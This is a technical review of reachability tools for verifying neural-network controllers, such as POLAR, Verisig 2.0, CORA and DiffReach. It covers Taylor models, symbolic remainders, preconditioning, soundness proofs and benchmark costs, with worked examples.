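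They needed symbolic remainders because their main technique creates large remainders. This technique breaks a large system into smaller ones by replacing some state variables with intervals, as if those variables were unknown disturbances that change over time. Each replacement adds uncertainty at every step, and ordinary Taylor-model integration lets it accumulate.

One of their examples is the Higgins–Sel'kov oscillator, a model of an enzyme reaction. It has only two state variables, and its parameters can vary over time by up to 0.0002. With a time step of 0.02 and order 6, Flow* failed at time 4.44 because the remainder exploded. Reducing the step to 0.002 and raising the order to 7 took 182 seconds and only reached time 4.51. With symbolic remainders and the original step and order, the calculation reached time 10 in 18 seconds. The finer settings reduce the new error in each step,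 so their failure suggests that the accumulation of error across steps was the main problem.

The quadratic running time matters more for differential equations, because a calculation may take thousands of steps while a controller has only a few layers. Chen and Sankaranarayanan therefore limit the length of the two lists. When the lists reach the limit, the program empties them and computes the next remainder in the ordinary way. The time is then quadratic in the limit but only linear in the number of steps. The enzyme calculation used a limit of 400 and took 500 steps, so the program emptied the lists once. POLAR's published algorithm has no such limit within the network, and networks with a handful of layers don't need one.

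### Verisig and its treatment of activation functions

Verisig 2.0, the closest competitor to POLAR, also passes Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. It uses two older techniques, preconditioning and shrink wrapping, to limit the growth of remainders.

The original Verisig tool worked differently. The sigmoid and tanh are both solutions of quadratic differential equations, so a tool for differential equations can compute them. For a pre-activation z, let g(t) = sigmoid(z·t). Then

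g′ = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5.

Solving this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 gives g(1) = sigmoid(z), the neuron's output. For tanh, the equation is g′ = z·(1 − g²) with g(0) = 0. Verisig turned the whole network into a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between sets of differential equations, and passed it to Flow* together with the plant. This required no new reachability software, but Flow* had to solve differential equations just to evaluate the network. According to *POLAR*, the approach did not scale beyond very small systems.

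*Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) improved the method by replacing the differential equation with a Taylor series and a worst-case error bound. *Verisig 2.0* (2021), by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, kept this representation. The tool expands the sigmoid or tanh around the midpoint of the pre-activation range and bounds the error with Taylor's theorem, essentially as in POLAR's Taylor option. It has no Bernstein alternative for wide ranges or for ReLU, but on sigmoid and tanh networks with narrow ranges, the two tools should approximate each neuron about equally well. Any large difference between them on such networks is therefore more likely to come from how they handle the remainders.

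### Preconditioning

Preconditioning rotates a set so that its sides line up with the coordinate axes before the program puts a box around it. The diamond from the first example has area 8, and the smallest upright box around it has area 16. Rotating the diamond by 45 degrees lines its sides up with the axes, so the smallest upright box around it also has area 8.

For a general Taylor model, the right rotation isn't obvious because the polynomial part describes a curved shape. Ivanov and colleagues first rescale the variables so that each ranges over [−1, 1]. After rescaling, the linear terms usually contribute most to the overestimation, so Ivanov and colleagues use the matrix of linear coefficients to choose the rotation. They apply the standard QR decomposition to factor this matrix as U·R, where U preserves lengths and angles and R has only zeros below its diagonal. For the matrix A with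 rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), this gives U = A/√2, and R is √2 times the identity.

The pre-activation vector is then c + U·y, where c is the constant part and y is a new vector of variables containing R, the rotated higher-order terms and the rotated remainder. The program applies the Taylor approximation of the activation function to c + U·y, which has no remainder, and then substitutes the Taylor model of y. It repeats this for each layer. Ivanov and colleagues considered leaving the layers as an unevaluated chain, but expected the benefit to fall after the first layer because most of the variation would be in the last factor of the chain.

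Preconditioning does not prevent the loss in the two-neuron network. The published algorithm multiplies the incoming Taylor model by the weights before the rotation, and interval arithmetic in that step turns the error into two independent intervals, ±0.01 for one neuron and ±0.005 for the other. After the rotation and substitution, the output layer would still add these intervals, giving at least ±0.015.

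Chen and Sankaranarayanan make a similar distinction for differential equations. They write that preconditioning reduces the new remainder in each step, while symbolic remainders limit how much the remainders accumulate over many steps, so a tool could use both. *POLAR* argues more broadly that composing Taylor models often causes overestimation even with preconditioning and shrink wrapping.

### Shrink wrapping

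Preconditioning can't keep remainders small forever. Once the remainder makes up a large part of a Taylor model, further calculations behave much like plain interval arithmetic. Shrink wrapping replaces the model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder, which puts the uncertainty in the polynomial, where the program can track it again.

The standard version multiplies the model by the inverse of its linear part, then enlarges the polynomial until it covers the old remainder. Ivanov and colleagues found that a simpler version was just as precise in their first experiments. It encloses the entire set of states in the smallest possible box and introduces one new variable for each side. Verisig 2.0 does this when the remainder is wider than 0.000001 and makes up more than 1% of the total range. Doing it too often would add error, because each replacement discards information from the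 old polynomials.

The one-state control loop, in which u is within 0.1 of −x and x becomes x + 0.5u, shows how well this can work. The remainder makes up about 9% of the range after the first step, so Verisig 2.0's rule would apply immediately. If the program introduces a fresh variable after every step, the half-width h becomes 0.5h + 0.05 each time. After five steps, h is 0.128, the smallest valid half-width, whereas ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic gives 0.691.

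The box around a set of states loses the relations between the variables, unless there is only one state variable, in which case the box is the set itself. Applying the box version of shrink wrapping after each map in this section's first example would turn the diamond into a square and give a radius of 4, the same as plain interval arithmetic.

Shrink wrapping also removes the record of which starting state leads to which point in the box, because the fresh variables describe the state at the moment of replacement. Verisig 2.0 therefore seems to be a functional method only between two replacements, although Wang and colleagues classify it as functional without this qualification. POLAR keeps the connection to the starting state because its symbolic remainder leaves the polynomials in x₀ unchanged.

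The best evidence for preconditioning and shrink wrapping is a comparison of Verisig 2.0 with the earlier Verisig, which Ivanov and colleagues treat as a baseline because it also propagates Taylor models. Verisig 2.0 produced a result for 16 of their 17 controllers, and Verisig for 11. Verisig 2.0's reachable sets were also tighter, especially for an adaptive cruise control system with a larger input space. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two techniques.

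Verisig 2.0 remained sensitive to network size even with both techniques. On a benchmark in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill, Ivanov and colleagues found that remainders grew much faster with larger networks, though each shrink wrapping reset them to zero. They warn that this growth is hard to interpret by itself, since it also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable set. But one would expect faster growth in wider networks if a tool boxes each neuron's error separately at every layer.

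## Closing the loop with the plant

After the output layer, POLAR has a Taylor model of every control input as a function of the starting state x₀. It then encloses the plant's response to these inputs and passes the result to the next control step.

### One control step

Suppose the state at the start of a control step has the Taylor model p(x₀) + I. The closed-loop algorithm in *POLAR* then works as follows.

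1. Pass p(x₀) + I through the network. The result is a Taylor model q(x₀) + J of the control input.
2. Treat the control inputs as extra state variables that stay constant, which gives the system x′ = f(x, u), u′ = 0. Its initial values are the two Taylor models.
3. Divide the control step into N equal time steps and compute one flowpipe for each. A flowpipe is a Taylor model in x₀ and a local time τ, which runs from zero to the length of the time step.
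4. Set τ to its final value in the last flowpipe. This leaves a Taylor model in x₀ alone, which is the state at the start of the next control step.

In every control step, x₀ means the state at time zero, so even after 50 steps the polynomials describe the current state in terms of the initial state. The control inputs are already polynomials in x₀, so the number of variables stays the same however long the analysis runs.

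The polynomials do have to describe a longer history at each step, though, and truncation adds to the remainder each time.

### Enclosing the plant's motion

The POLAR papers take the flowpipe calculation from earlier work on differential equations and don't describe it in detail. The usual method rewrites the differential equation as an integral:

x(τ) = x(0) + ∫₀^τ f(x(s), u) ds.

The right-hand side defines the Picard operator, which turns one guess for the whole motion into another. The true motion is the only one the operator leaves unchanged. Applying the operator a few times to a constant guess and dropping terms above the chosen order gives the polynomial part of the flowpipe.

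To find the remainder, the program guesses an interval I and applies the rule to p + I in Taylor-model arithmetic. If the new remainder lies inside I, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, and the program has to try a larger interval or a shorter time step.

For example, let the plant be x′ = x² + u with x₀ in [−0.5, 0.5], and let the network's output be within 0.1 of −x₀. The control step is 0.1 long and has a single flowpipe of order 3, where powers of τ count towards the order. Starting from the guess x = x₀, the rule gives

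p = x₀ − x₀τ + x₀²τ.

Applying it again adds only terms of degree 4 or more, so this is the final polynomial. Suppose the remainder is ±r. The new remainder has three parts.

| Source of error | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Terms above degree 3 | [−0.0038, 0.0002] |
| Controller error of ±0.1, acting for 0.1 time units | ±0.01 |
| Assumed error in x, acting through x² | ±0.1(r + r²) |

With r = 0.01, the total is [−0.0148, 0.0112], which extends beyond ±0.01, so the check fails. With r = 0.02, the total is [−0.0158, 0.0122], which lies inside ±0.02, so the check succeeds. Applying the rule once more to this smaller interval tightens it to [−0.0154, 0.0118]. At τ = 0.1, the state is therefore

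0.9x₀ + 0.1x₀² + [−0.0154, 0.0118],

and this Taylor model enters the network at the next control step.

The check works because the rule sends every continuous motion inside the enclosure to a motion that is also inside it. By Schauder's fixed-point theorem, the rule therefore leaves at least one of those motions unchanged. That motion solves the differential equation, and it is the only solution because f is locally Lipschitz. A successful check therefore also proves that the solution exists for the whole time step.

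The time step must be short enough for the check to pass. If it were 1 instead of 0.1, the third contribution alone would be r + r², which is always more than r. No guess could then pass, even though every trajectory of this plant is well behaved over that time. Dividing the control step into several flowpipes avoids this problem but requires more computation.

The enclosure holds for every τ in the time step, so the flowpipes also cover the motion between network calls. If a vehicle can briefly enter an unsafe region between two calls, the flowpipes will overlap that region.

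### Discrete-time plants

If the plant is a difference equation, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), there is nothing to integrate. POLAR substitutes the Taylor models of the state and control input into f and obtains the next state directly. One of its benchmarks is the car that must build momentum to climb a hill. With position s and velocity v, the update is

s → s + v,
v → v + 0.0015u − 0.0025·cos(3s).

The car starts at rest with s in [−0.53, −0.5], and after 150 steps it should have s ≥ 0.2 and v ≥ 0. Apart from the network, only the cosine needs a polynomial approximation.

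The guarantee then covers only the discrete times. This is enough if the discrete model is itself the system being studied, but often it approximates a continuous plant. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, advance their plants with a Runge–Kutta formula, a standard numerical approximation, and state that their certificates apply to the resulting discrete map. Extending the certificates to the continuous plant would require a bound on the formula's error at each step and an enclosure of the states between steps. The error is small, and halving the step divides it by about 32, but their sets don't include it. POLAR's continuous-time flowpipes cover both the numerical error and the states between steps.

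### Processing before and after the network

POLAR-Express also encloses the results of the calculations done before and after the network. Wang and colleagues describe each stage as a list of rules of the form "if these inequalities hold, apply this formula". The conditions, called guards, must not overlap. The formulas may combine polynomials with sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms and square roots, and the rules can also describe a lookup table.

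Suppose a limiter keeps the control input between −1 and 1, and the network's output is v = 1.2x₀ ± 0.1, with x₀ in [−1, 1].

| Guard | Control input | Starting states that may satisfy the guard |
|---|---|---|
| v ≤ −1 | −1 | [−1, −0.75] |
| −1 < v < 1 | v | [−0.917, 0.917] |
| v ≥ 1 | 1 | [0.75, 1] |

The part of a Taylor model that satisfies a guard is generally not a Taylor model. POLAR-Express therefore uses domain contraction, which keeps the polynomial but shrinks the box of starting states, as in the last column. The boxes overlap for x₀ between 0.75 and 0.917, even though the guards don't, because the remainder makes it uncertain whether the limiter is active there. The analysis has to keep both possibilities for those states.

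Contraction can also fail to remove starting states that the guard excludes. If v = x₀ + y₀, with both variables in [0, 1], the guard v ≥ 1 excludes half of the square. But every value of x₀ still satisfies the guard for some y₀, and vice versa, so the box doesn't shrink.

Guards let the tool handle controllers that jump between actions, which a network with continuous activations can't do by itself. In one benchmark, a quadrotor follows a planner whose velocity changes abruptly at times 2, 4 and 5. The network is a classifier that selects one of a finite set of control actions, and a post-processing stage can express this selection with guards that compare the network's outputs. The task is to prove that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 of the planner in every direction for 30 control steps.

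If two actions remained possible at each step, POLAR-Express would have to follow 2³⁰ (about a billion) sequences of actions. Wang and colleagues don't explain how the tool merges or discards branches. But it verifies this benchmark, so presumably only a few branches remain open at any time.

### The soundness theorem

The main theorem in *POLAR* concerns each starting state separately. Number the control steps j = 1, 2, … and the flowpipes within each step i = 1, …, N, and let h = δ/N be the length of a time step. If F is flowpipe i of control step j, then for every x₀ in the initial set and every τ in [0, h],

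Φ(x₀, (j − 1)δ + (i − 1)h + τ) ∈ F(x₀, τ),

where Φ is the true flowmap. So if one substitutes a particular starting state into the flowpipe, the resulting box contains the state that the system reaches from there.

The proof is by induction over control steps.

- **First step.** The state is exactly x₀. The layer-by-layer argument shows that the network's Taylor model contains κ(x₀) for every x₀. The flowpipe calculation then encloses the solution that starts at x₀ with that control input.
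- **Later steps.** Assume that the Taylor model of the state at time (j − 1)δ contains the true state for every x₀. The network's Taylor model then contains the true control input for every x₀, so the new flowpipes contain the true motion. At the end of the last flowpipe, this gives the assumption needed for step j + 1.

(In the second part, the printed proof has jδ where it needs (j − 1)δ, but the argument is correct.)

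The proof does not cover pre-processing or post-processing. Wang and colleagues state the same theorem for POLAR-Express, whose algorithm has both, but give no new proof. The extension is straightforward if no guard splits the set of states. If one does, several flowpipes cover the same period, so the theorem needs a small change: for each starting state x₀, at least one branch whose box includes x₀ must contain the true state.

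A Taylor model bounds the state reached from each starting state, which is more useful than a single bound for the whole initial set. Suppose that in the example with x′ = x² + u, states above 0.4 are unsafe at time 0.1. The complete enclosure reaches 0.487, so the result for the initial set is "Unknown". But the upper bound 0.9x₀ + 0.1x₀² + 0.0118 stays below 0.4 for every x₀ up to about 0.412, so the same Taylor model proves that most of the initial set is safe at that time, with no further reachability analysis. With only the range [−0.440, 0.487], an engineer would have to divide the initial set and repeat the calculation for each part.

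### What the theorem assumes

The theorem takes the plant's equations as given. The spacecraft benchmark shows how an error could enter at this point. Its speed limit is 0.2 plus 0.002054 times the distance to the origin, so the limit should change at the rate

0.002054·(x·v_x + y·v_y)/distance.

Wang and colleagues print this equation with the speed limit in the denominator instead of the distance. At the centre of the initial set, the distance is about 35.4 and the limit is 0.273, so the printed rate is about 130 times too large. This may be only a misprint in the paper. If the tool analysed the printed equation, the theorem would still hold, but the proof of safety would apply to the wrong speed limit.

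The model also leaves out disturbances, so the guarantee doesn't cover wind, sensor errors or a controller that responds late. *POLAR* suggests that the initial set can represent errors in estimating the state, but this covers uncertainty only at time zero, because in the model the network receives the exact state at every later call. A bounded sensor error would be easy to add by widening the remainder of the network's input at each call, and the induction would still work.

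Both papers require the activation functions to be continuous. The sampled Bernstein bound also requires a Lipschitz constant on the pre-activation range, which sigmoid, tanh and ReLU all have. The function √|z| is continuous but infinitely steep at zero, so it would need a different error bound.

The proof's last assumption is that every calculation is exact, but a processor normally rounds each result to about 16 significant digits. An interval computed with ordinary rounding can therefore exclude a value that should lie at its edge. To keep the guarantee, a program has to round lower ends down and upper ends up, and add the rounding errors in the polynomial coefficients to the remainder. It must also account for rounding in the matrix products of the symbolic remainders and in the measured errors of the Bernstein polynomials.

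Neither POLAR paper mentions rounding, so the published proof shows that the algorithm is correct but not that the program is. The practical effect is probably small. The narrowest remainder in POLAR's published quadrotor tests is 0.000062 wide, while a single rounding error is around 10⁻¹⁶ for numbers near 1. Rounding could usually change a verdict only if the errors accumulated a great deal or the reachable set came extremely close to an unsafe state. But a tool that offers mathematical proof should exclude even these cases. Simulation can expose a clearly wrong enclosure, as it did for a rival tool in Wang and colleagues' tests, but it can't show that an enclosure is right.

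### Range methods, functional methods and polynomial zonotopes

The table below shows how the tools in each of Wang and colleagues' two classes represent sets.

| Tool | Class | Representation of sets | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | Range | Intervals and Taylor models | Continuous |
| NNV | Range | ImageStars | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid |
| JuliaReach | Range | Zonotopes and Taylor models | Continuous |
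| CORA | Range | Polynomial zonotopes | Continuous |
| RINO | Range | Intervals and interval Taylor series | Differentiable |
| Verisig 2.0 | Functional | Taylor models | Differentiable |
| POLAR-Express | Functional | Taylor models | Continuous |

A method can use polynomials without being functional. RINO's interval Taylor series are polynomials in time with interval coefficients. They record how the set of states moves but not which starting state leads to which point. When α,β-CROWN is combined with Flow*, Flow* uses Taylor models for the plant, but α,β-CROWN returns only a range of control inputs, so every network call loses the relation between the control input and the state.

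CORA is harder to classify. A polynomial zonotope describes a set with factors α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Every point has the form

centre + (polynomial in the α's) + (linear combination of the β's).

The same factors appear in every coordinate of the set, so if the state and control input are both coordinates, the set records how they vary together.

The earlier loop, in which u is within 0.1 of −x and x becomes x + 0.5u, shows the effect. If x starts at α and the control input is u = −x + 0.1β, with a new β for each step, the state develops as follows.

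| Control steps | State | Half-width | Half-width with a Taylor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5α + 0.05β₁ | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25α + 0.025β₁ + 0.05β₂ | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125α + 0.0125β₁ + 0.025β₂ + 0.05β₃ | 0.2125 | 0.3625 |

The polynomial zonotope gives the smallest valid half-width at every step. The errors in the state and the control input both contain β₁, so half of its contribution cancels instead of adding up. But every step adds a factor, so a practical tool must regularly replace the set with a simpler, larger one. Each replacement discards some of the relations between the errors.

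Wang and colleagues object that the variables of a polynomial zonotope are not those of the flowmap. This is true of the definition, which treats the factors only as labels for points in a set, but a calculation can use the flowmap's variables as factors. In the example above, α is the starting state, so fixing α gives an enclosure of the states reachable from that starting point. For an initial box in several dimensions, each α is a starting coordinate rescaled to [−1, 1]. If a tool keeps these factors unchanged throughout the loop, its polynomial zonotope is a Taylor model with a zonotope as its remainder. The link to the starting state is lost only when a simplification replaces or removes the original factors. Wang and colleagues don't examine how often this happens in CORA.

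Xie and Alanwar partly support both sides of the argument. They write that the shared factors carry dependencies between the state coordinates, and they treat the controller and plant as one map built from elementary operations, so the control input doesn't have to become a separate range before it reaches the plant. However, their soundness proof establishes only that each computed set contains the whole set of reachable states, and it doesn't cover individual starting states. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the guarantee is therefore for a range, even though the calculation tracks dependencies.

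Their own contribution is a different polynomial for activation functions. Chebyshev interpolation matches a function at points that cluster towards the ends of the range, which keeps the worst-case error small. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4] at degree 4, they report errors of 0.82 for the Taylor polynomial, 0.092 for the Bernstein polynomial and 0.031 for the Chebyshev polynomial. At degree 8, the Bernstein error is 0.059 and the Chebyshev error is 0.0018. The set calculation needs only a polynomial and an error bound for each activation, so a Taylor-model tool such as POLAR could also use Chebyshev polynomials.

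The improvement is much smaller in closed loops. Xie and Alanwar ran two versions of their method that differ only in using Taylor or Chebyshev polynomials, and measured the widest initial set each could handle. At degree 4, the Chebyshev version handled sets 25% to 67% wider for an oscillator with neural-network controllers, and 5% wider for a cruise controller. They attribute the limited gain to how both versions store sets, which loses precision with either type of polynomial. The comparison doesn't measure POLAR itself, which chooses between Taylor and Bernstein polynomials for each neuron and stores its errors differently.

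The division between range and functional methods is therefore a better guide to what a tool can prove about individual starting states than to how tight its results are. Terms from the controller and the plant can cancel as long as the state and control input share variables, even if those variables are not the coordinates of the starting state. This may be why CORA is nearly as tight as POLAR-Express on some of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, although they classify the two tools differently.

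## What each device contributes and how the cost grows

POLAR extends ordinary Taylor-model propagation by choosing between Taylor and Bernstein polynomials at each neuron and by using symbolic remainders. *POLAR* measures the effects of these two devices in an ablation study, which runs a method with some of its parts switched off.

The test system is a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) whose 12 state variables describe its position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons and sets three control inputs every 0.1 time units. The altitude starts near zero and should be between 0.94 and 1.06 after 50 control steps. The three position and three velocity variables each start in an interval [−r, r], where r is the radius of the initial set, and the other six variables start at zero.

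Each table cell gives the width of the altitude's remainder after 50 steps, in thousandths, followed by the running time. "Failed" means the tool could not compute flowpipes for all 50 steps.

| Radius | Order | Plain Taylor models | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.75, 229 s | 0.68, 228 s | 0.13, 233 s | 0.12, 231 s |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.52, 273 s | 0.50, 274 s | 0.065, 251 s | 0.065, 251 s |
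| 0.05 | 4 | 0.49, 332 s | 0.47, 336 s | 0.062, 270 s | 0.062, 270 s |
| 0.1 | 2 | Failed | 10, 325 s | 2.3, 319 s | 1.1, 289 s |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.8, 352 s | 1.7, 349 s | 0.22, 287 s | 0.22, 287 s |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.6, 431 s | 1.5, 427 s | 0.19, 304 s | 0.19, 304 s |
| 0.2 | 2 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.0, 721 s | 7.8, 670 s | 1.9, 412 s | 1.6, 394 s |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.0, 761 s | 4.7, 728 s | 0.92, 403 s | 0.81, 396 s |
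| 0.4 | 2 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 0.4 | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 0.4 | 4 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 37, 1,271 s |

### Symbolic remainders do most of the work

In every case where plain Taylor models finish, adding symbolic remainders alone makes the altitude's remainder 4.7 to 8.4 times narrower, while adding Bernstein polynomials alone makes it only 4% to 13% narrower. *POLAR* claims that each device significantly improves the results by itself. This is clearly true of symbolic remainders but seems too strong for Bernstein polynomials.

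The best evidence for Bernstein polynomials alone is the run with radius 0.1 and order 2, which fails without them. But raising the order of the plain Taylor models from 2 to 3 also prevents the failure. It gives a remainder less than a fifth as wide and takes 8% more time.

Bernstein polynomials help more when combined with symbolic remainders, when the calculation is close to failing. They halve the remainder at radius 0.1 and order 2, and at radius 0.4 the calculation finishes only with both. This is probably because errors compound from layer to layer, so a small reduction in an early layer can determine whether the remainder stays bounded.

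The gain from symbolic remainders is much smaller than the factor of 260 estimated earlier for three layers of 64 neurons with random weights. One reason is that the altitude's remainder also contains errors from the plant's equations, which the symbolic treatment inside the network doesn't reduce.

Tighter remainders also save time. At radius 0.2 and order 3, symbolic remainders cut the running time from 721 to 412 seconds, even though they require additional matrix products. *POLAR* attributes this to the smaller set of states that the tool has to follow afterwards.

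For small initial sets, the devices may not change the verification result. At radius 0.1 and order 3, the plain remainder is 0.0018, which is 1.5% of the target interval's width of 0.12, so the range of the polynomial part probably matters more. At radius 0.4, the remainder is 0.037 even with both devices, almost a third of the target's width.

The study covers one system and one controller, so the factors could be different for others. It also doesn't test the ReLU method, because all the hidden neurons are sigmoids.

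### How often a Bernstein polynomial wins

With 192 hidden neurons and 50 control steps, each run involves 9,600 choices between a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial. The table gives the percentage of times the Bernstein polynomial was chosen.

| Radius | Order | Bernstein only | With symbolic remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 5.79% | 1.34% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 3.62% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 3.57% | 0% |
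| 0.1 | 2 | 9.68% | 4.80% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.85% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6.70% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4.03% | 0.77% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4.38% | 0.07% |
| 0.4 | 4 | Failed | 3.25% |

*POLAR* attributes the low percentages to narrow pre-activation ranges, where the Lagrange bound for a Taylor polynomial is tighter than the sampled bound for a Bernstein polynomial. This fits the earlier comparison for tanh, in which the two order-3 bounds were equal on a range of about ±0.7. The equivalent range for a sigmoid is ±1.4, so most neurons in these runs probably had ranges narrower than ±1.4. Symbolic remainders narrow the ranges further, so Bernstein is better for even fewer neurons.

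At radius 0.2 and order 4, 0.07% is about seven of 9,600 choices, yet the final remainder is 12% narrower than with symbolic remainders alone. A few neurons with wide ranges may therefore cause a noticeable part of the error.

*POLAR* also states that, for a given initial set, Bernstein polynomials are chosen more often when the remainders are larger. The table has one exception, at radius 0.2 without symbolic remainders, where the share of Bernstein polynomials rises slightly from order 3 to order 4 although the remainder shrinks from 0.0078 to 0.0047.

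The ablation is not reliable evidence of how much time the selection rule takes. The second substitution at every neuron should take noticeable time, but at radius 0.05, adding the Bernstein option changes the total running time by about 1% at most. In all four settings where the program never selected the Bernstein option, the times with and without it match to the second. Either the program selects with less computation than the paper describes, or the table repeats one measurement in both columns.

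### Counting the terms

A polynomial of order k in n variables has up to C(n + k, k) terms, where C is a binomial coefficient. Each term distributes at most k factors among the n variables, so it corresponds to a row of k marks and n dividers. The dividers separate the marks into n + 1 groups, one for each variable and one for unused factors. Choosing which k of the n + k positions hold marks determines the term.

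| Variables n | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 28 | 84 | 210 |
| 12 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 |
| 72 | 2,701 | 67,525 | 1,282,975 |

Multiplying two order-4 polynomials term by term takes up to 225 multiplications with two variables and 3.3 million with twelve, including products the tool then truncates.

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, but six of them start at exactly zero, so the polynomials depend on only six uncertain quantities and have at most 210 terms at order 4. A test with uncertainty in all 12 variables would be harder and could take much longer.

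At radius 0.05, with both devices on, going from order 2 to order 4 raises the number of possible terms from 28 to 210, but the running time rises only from 231 to 270 seconds. The usual number of terms therefore seems to be below 210, probably because most of the higher-order terms are absent or too small to keep.

### Larger initial sets and larger networks

The size of the initial set affects how many terms matter. Suppose a starting coordinate is x = r·s, with s in [−1, 1]. A term of degree d then contains a factor of rᵈ, so doubling the radius doubles the linear terms but multiplies the degree-4 terms by 16. Increasing the radius from 0.05 to 0.4 multiplies the degree-4 terms by 4,096. *POLAR* similarly explains that a larger initial set requires the tool to keep more terms.

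At order 4 with both devices, the running times for the four radii are 270, 304, 396 and 1,271 seconds. Doubling the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 more than triples the time and makes the remainder 46 times as wide. Splitting the largest initial set into boxes of radius 0.2 would give much tighter results, but halving six intervals produces 64 boxes. At 396 seconds each, they would take about seven hours on one processor core, compared with 21 minutes for the whole set.

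*POLAR* also tests quadrotor networks of different sizes at radius 0.05, with 2 to 5 layers of 64 to 200 neurons each. The tool proved that the altitude reaches the target for every network, and the paper concludes that it scales well in both width and depth. This is plausible because the number of polynomial substitutions is proportional to the number of neurons. The work in the affine steps grows with the square of the width, and only the matrix products for symbolic remainders grow with its cube.

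Benchmarks 4 and 5, two of the smaller ones, give a rough check on how running time grows with network size. Both have three state variables and ten control steps, but the controller for Benchmark 5 has 7.5 times as many hidden neurons and about 42 times as many weights. Wang and colleagues report that, with sigmoid activations and one thread, the network part takes 0.17 seconds for Benchmark 4 and 3.7 seconds for Benchmark 5, or 22 times as long. This factor lies between the neuron and weight ratios, as expected if both substitutions and affine steps take time.

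Wang and colleagues say the main obstacles to larger problems are the number of state variables, the length of a control step and the number of steps. The plant's differential equations can take as long to process as the network. On the spacecraft docking benchmark, which has 120 control steps, the single-threaded tool takes 25.5 seconds for the network and 29.8 seconds for the differential equations.

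The tool's settings also affect the running time. A short 2024 description of POLAR-Express by Yang, Zhan and colleagues includes a worked example for the ReLU and tanh controller of Benchmark 1. The example uses Taylor models of order 6, and its printed output shows a running time of 11 seconds. The main paper lists 0.17 seconds for the same controller with one thread. The high order may explain part of the difference, but 11 seconds is also close to the 13 seconds that *POLAR* reported, so the output may come from the older program.

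### Twelve threads

POLAR-Express divides the neurons of each layer among several threads, but it does not divide the calculation for the plant. Wang and colleagues compared one thread with 12 on a six-core processor. The table gives only the time for the network part.

| System | One thread | 12 threads |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 809.4 s | 316.8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 25.5 s | 15.8 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 10.1 s | 8.0 s |
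| Adaptive cruise control | 4.4 s | 2.6 s |
| Benchmark 3, sigmoid | 7.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Benchmark 5, sigmoid | 3.7 s | 4.2 s |
| Benchmark 1, ReLU | 0.09 s | 0.54 s |

The network part of the quadrotor analysis ran 2.6 times as fast with 12 threads. The plant part took about 200 seconds either way, so the total fell from 1,007 to 529 seconds, a factor of 1.9. Even with unlimited threads, the whole analysis could run at most about five times as fast, because the plant part would still take about 200 seconds.

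The extra threads slowed down the analysis of 16 of the 29 controllers for which Wang and colleagues give times with and without them, including all 12 with ReLU in their hidden layers. For the five ReLU controllers with 20 neurons per layer, they added about 4 milliseconds per layer at each control step, probably from starting and synchronising the threads. This is a small delay, but a ReLU layer with short polynomials can take less than a millisecond on a single thread.

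Wang and colleagues recommend multithreading for high-dimensional systems, and the table supports this. Wide layers alone are not enough for multithreading to help. Benchmark 5 has 100 neurons per layer but ran more slowly with 12 threads, probably because its three state variables and small initial set keep the polynomials short.

### Fixed-size Taylor models on a graphics processor

A graphics processor can do far more arithmetic per second than six processor cores, but it works best on arrays whose size is known in advance. Ordinary Taylor models don't fit this pattern because the number of terms changes during the calculation. In May 2026, Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, introduced DiffReach, a tool that gives every Taylor model the same shape:

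F(z) = c + Az + Bτz + I.

Here z contains the n state variables and time, τ is time within the current step, c is a vector, A and B are matrices with n rows and n + 1 columns, and I is the remainder. A simpler version leaves out B. For 12 state variables, the full form takes 348 numbers, while an order-4 Taylor model of the same state can have 21,840 coefficients. For 72 variables, the counts are 10,728 and about 92 million.

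DiffReach's fixed shape discards most of the curvature. In the earlier example with x′ = x² + u, the flowpipe's polynomial was x₀ − x₀τ + x₀²τ. DiffReach's form can't represent the last term, so its range of [0, 0.025] would have to go into the remainder. That would nearly double the remainder's width, which was 0.027.

DiffReach handles the network with CROWN, which works backwards from the output to find a lower and an upper linear bound on the network's function, instead of propagating Taylor models layer by layer. Shen and Chou force the two bounds to have the same slope, so that they form a linear Taylor model. They also treat the incoming remainder as a set of extra inputs to the network. CROWN then finds one slope for each incoming error across all the layers, so positive and negative contributions can cancel before the tool computes an interval. In the two-neuron network from earlier,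 this would reduce the input error's contribution about as much as POLAR's symbolic remainders do.

POLAR carries the Taylor model through every layer of the network. Shen and Chou cite it among earlier combinations of Taylor models and network verifiers, which they say typically convert the Taylor model to an interval before the network, but that criticism doesn't apply to POLAR.

On an RTX 4090 graphics card, DiffReach took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12 state variables and 0.20 seconds for six coupled quadrotors with 72. The six-quadrotor test covered 100 time steps of 0.02 seconds, starting with errors of up to 0.05 in position and velocity. In the position coordinates, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated trajectories. Simulation can miss extreme cases, so the true overestimation is at most that large.

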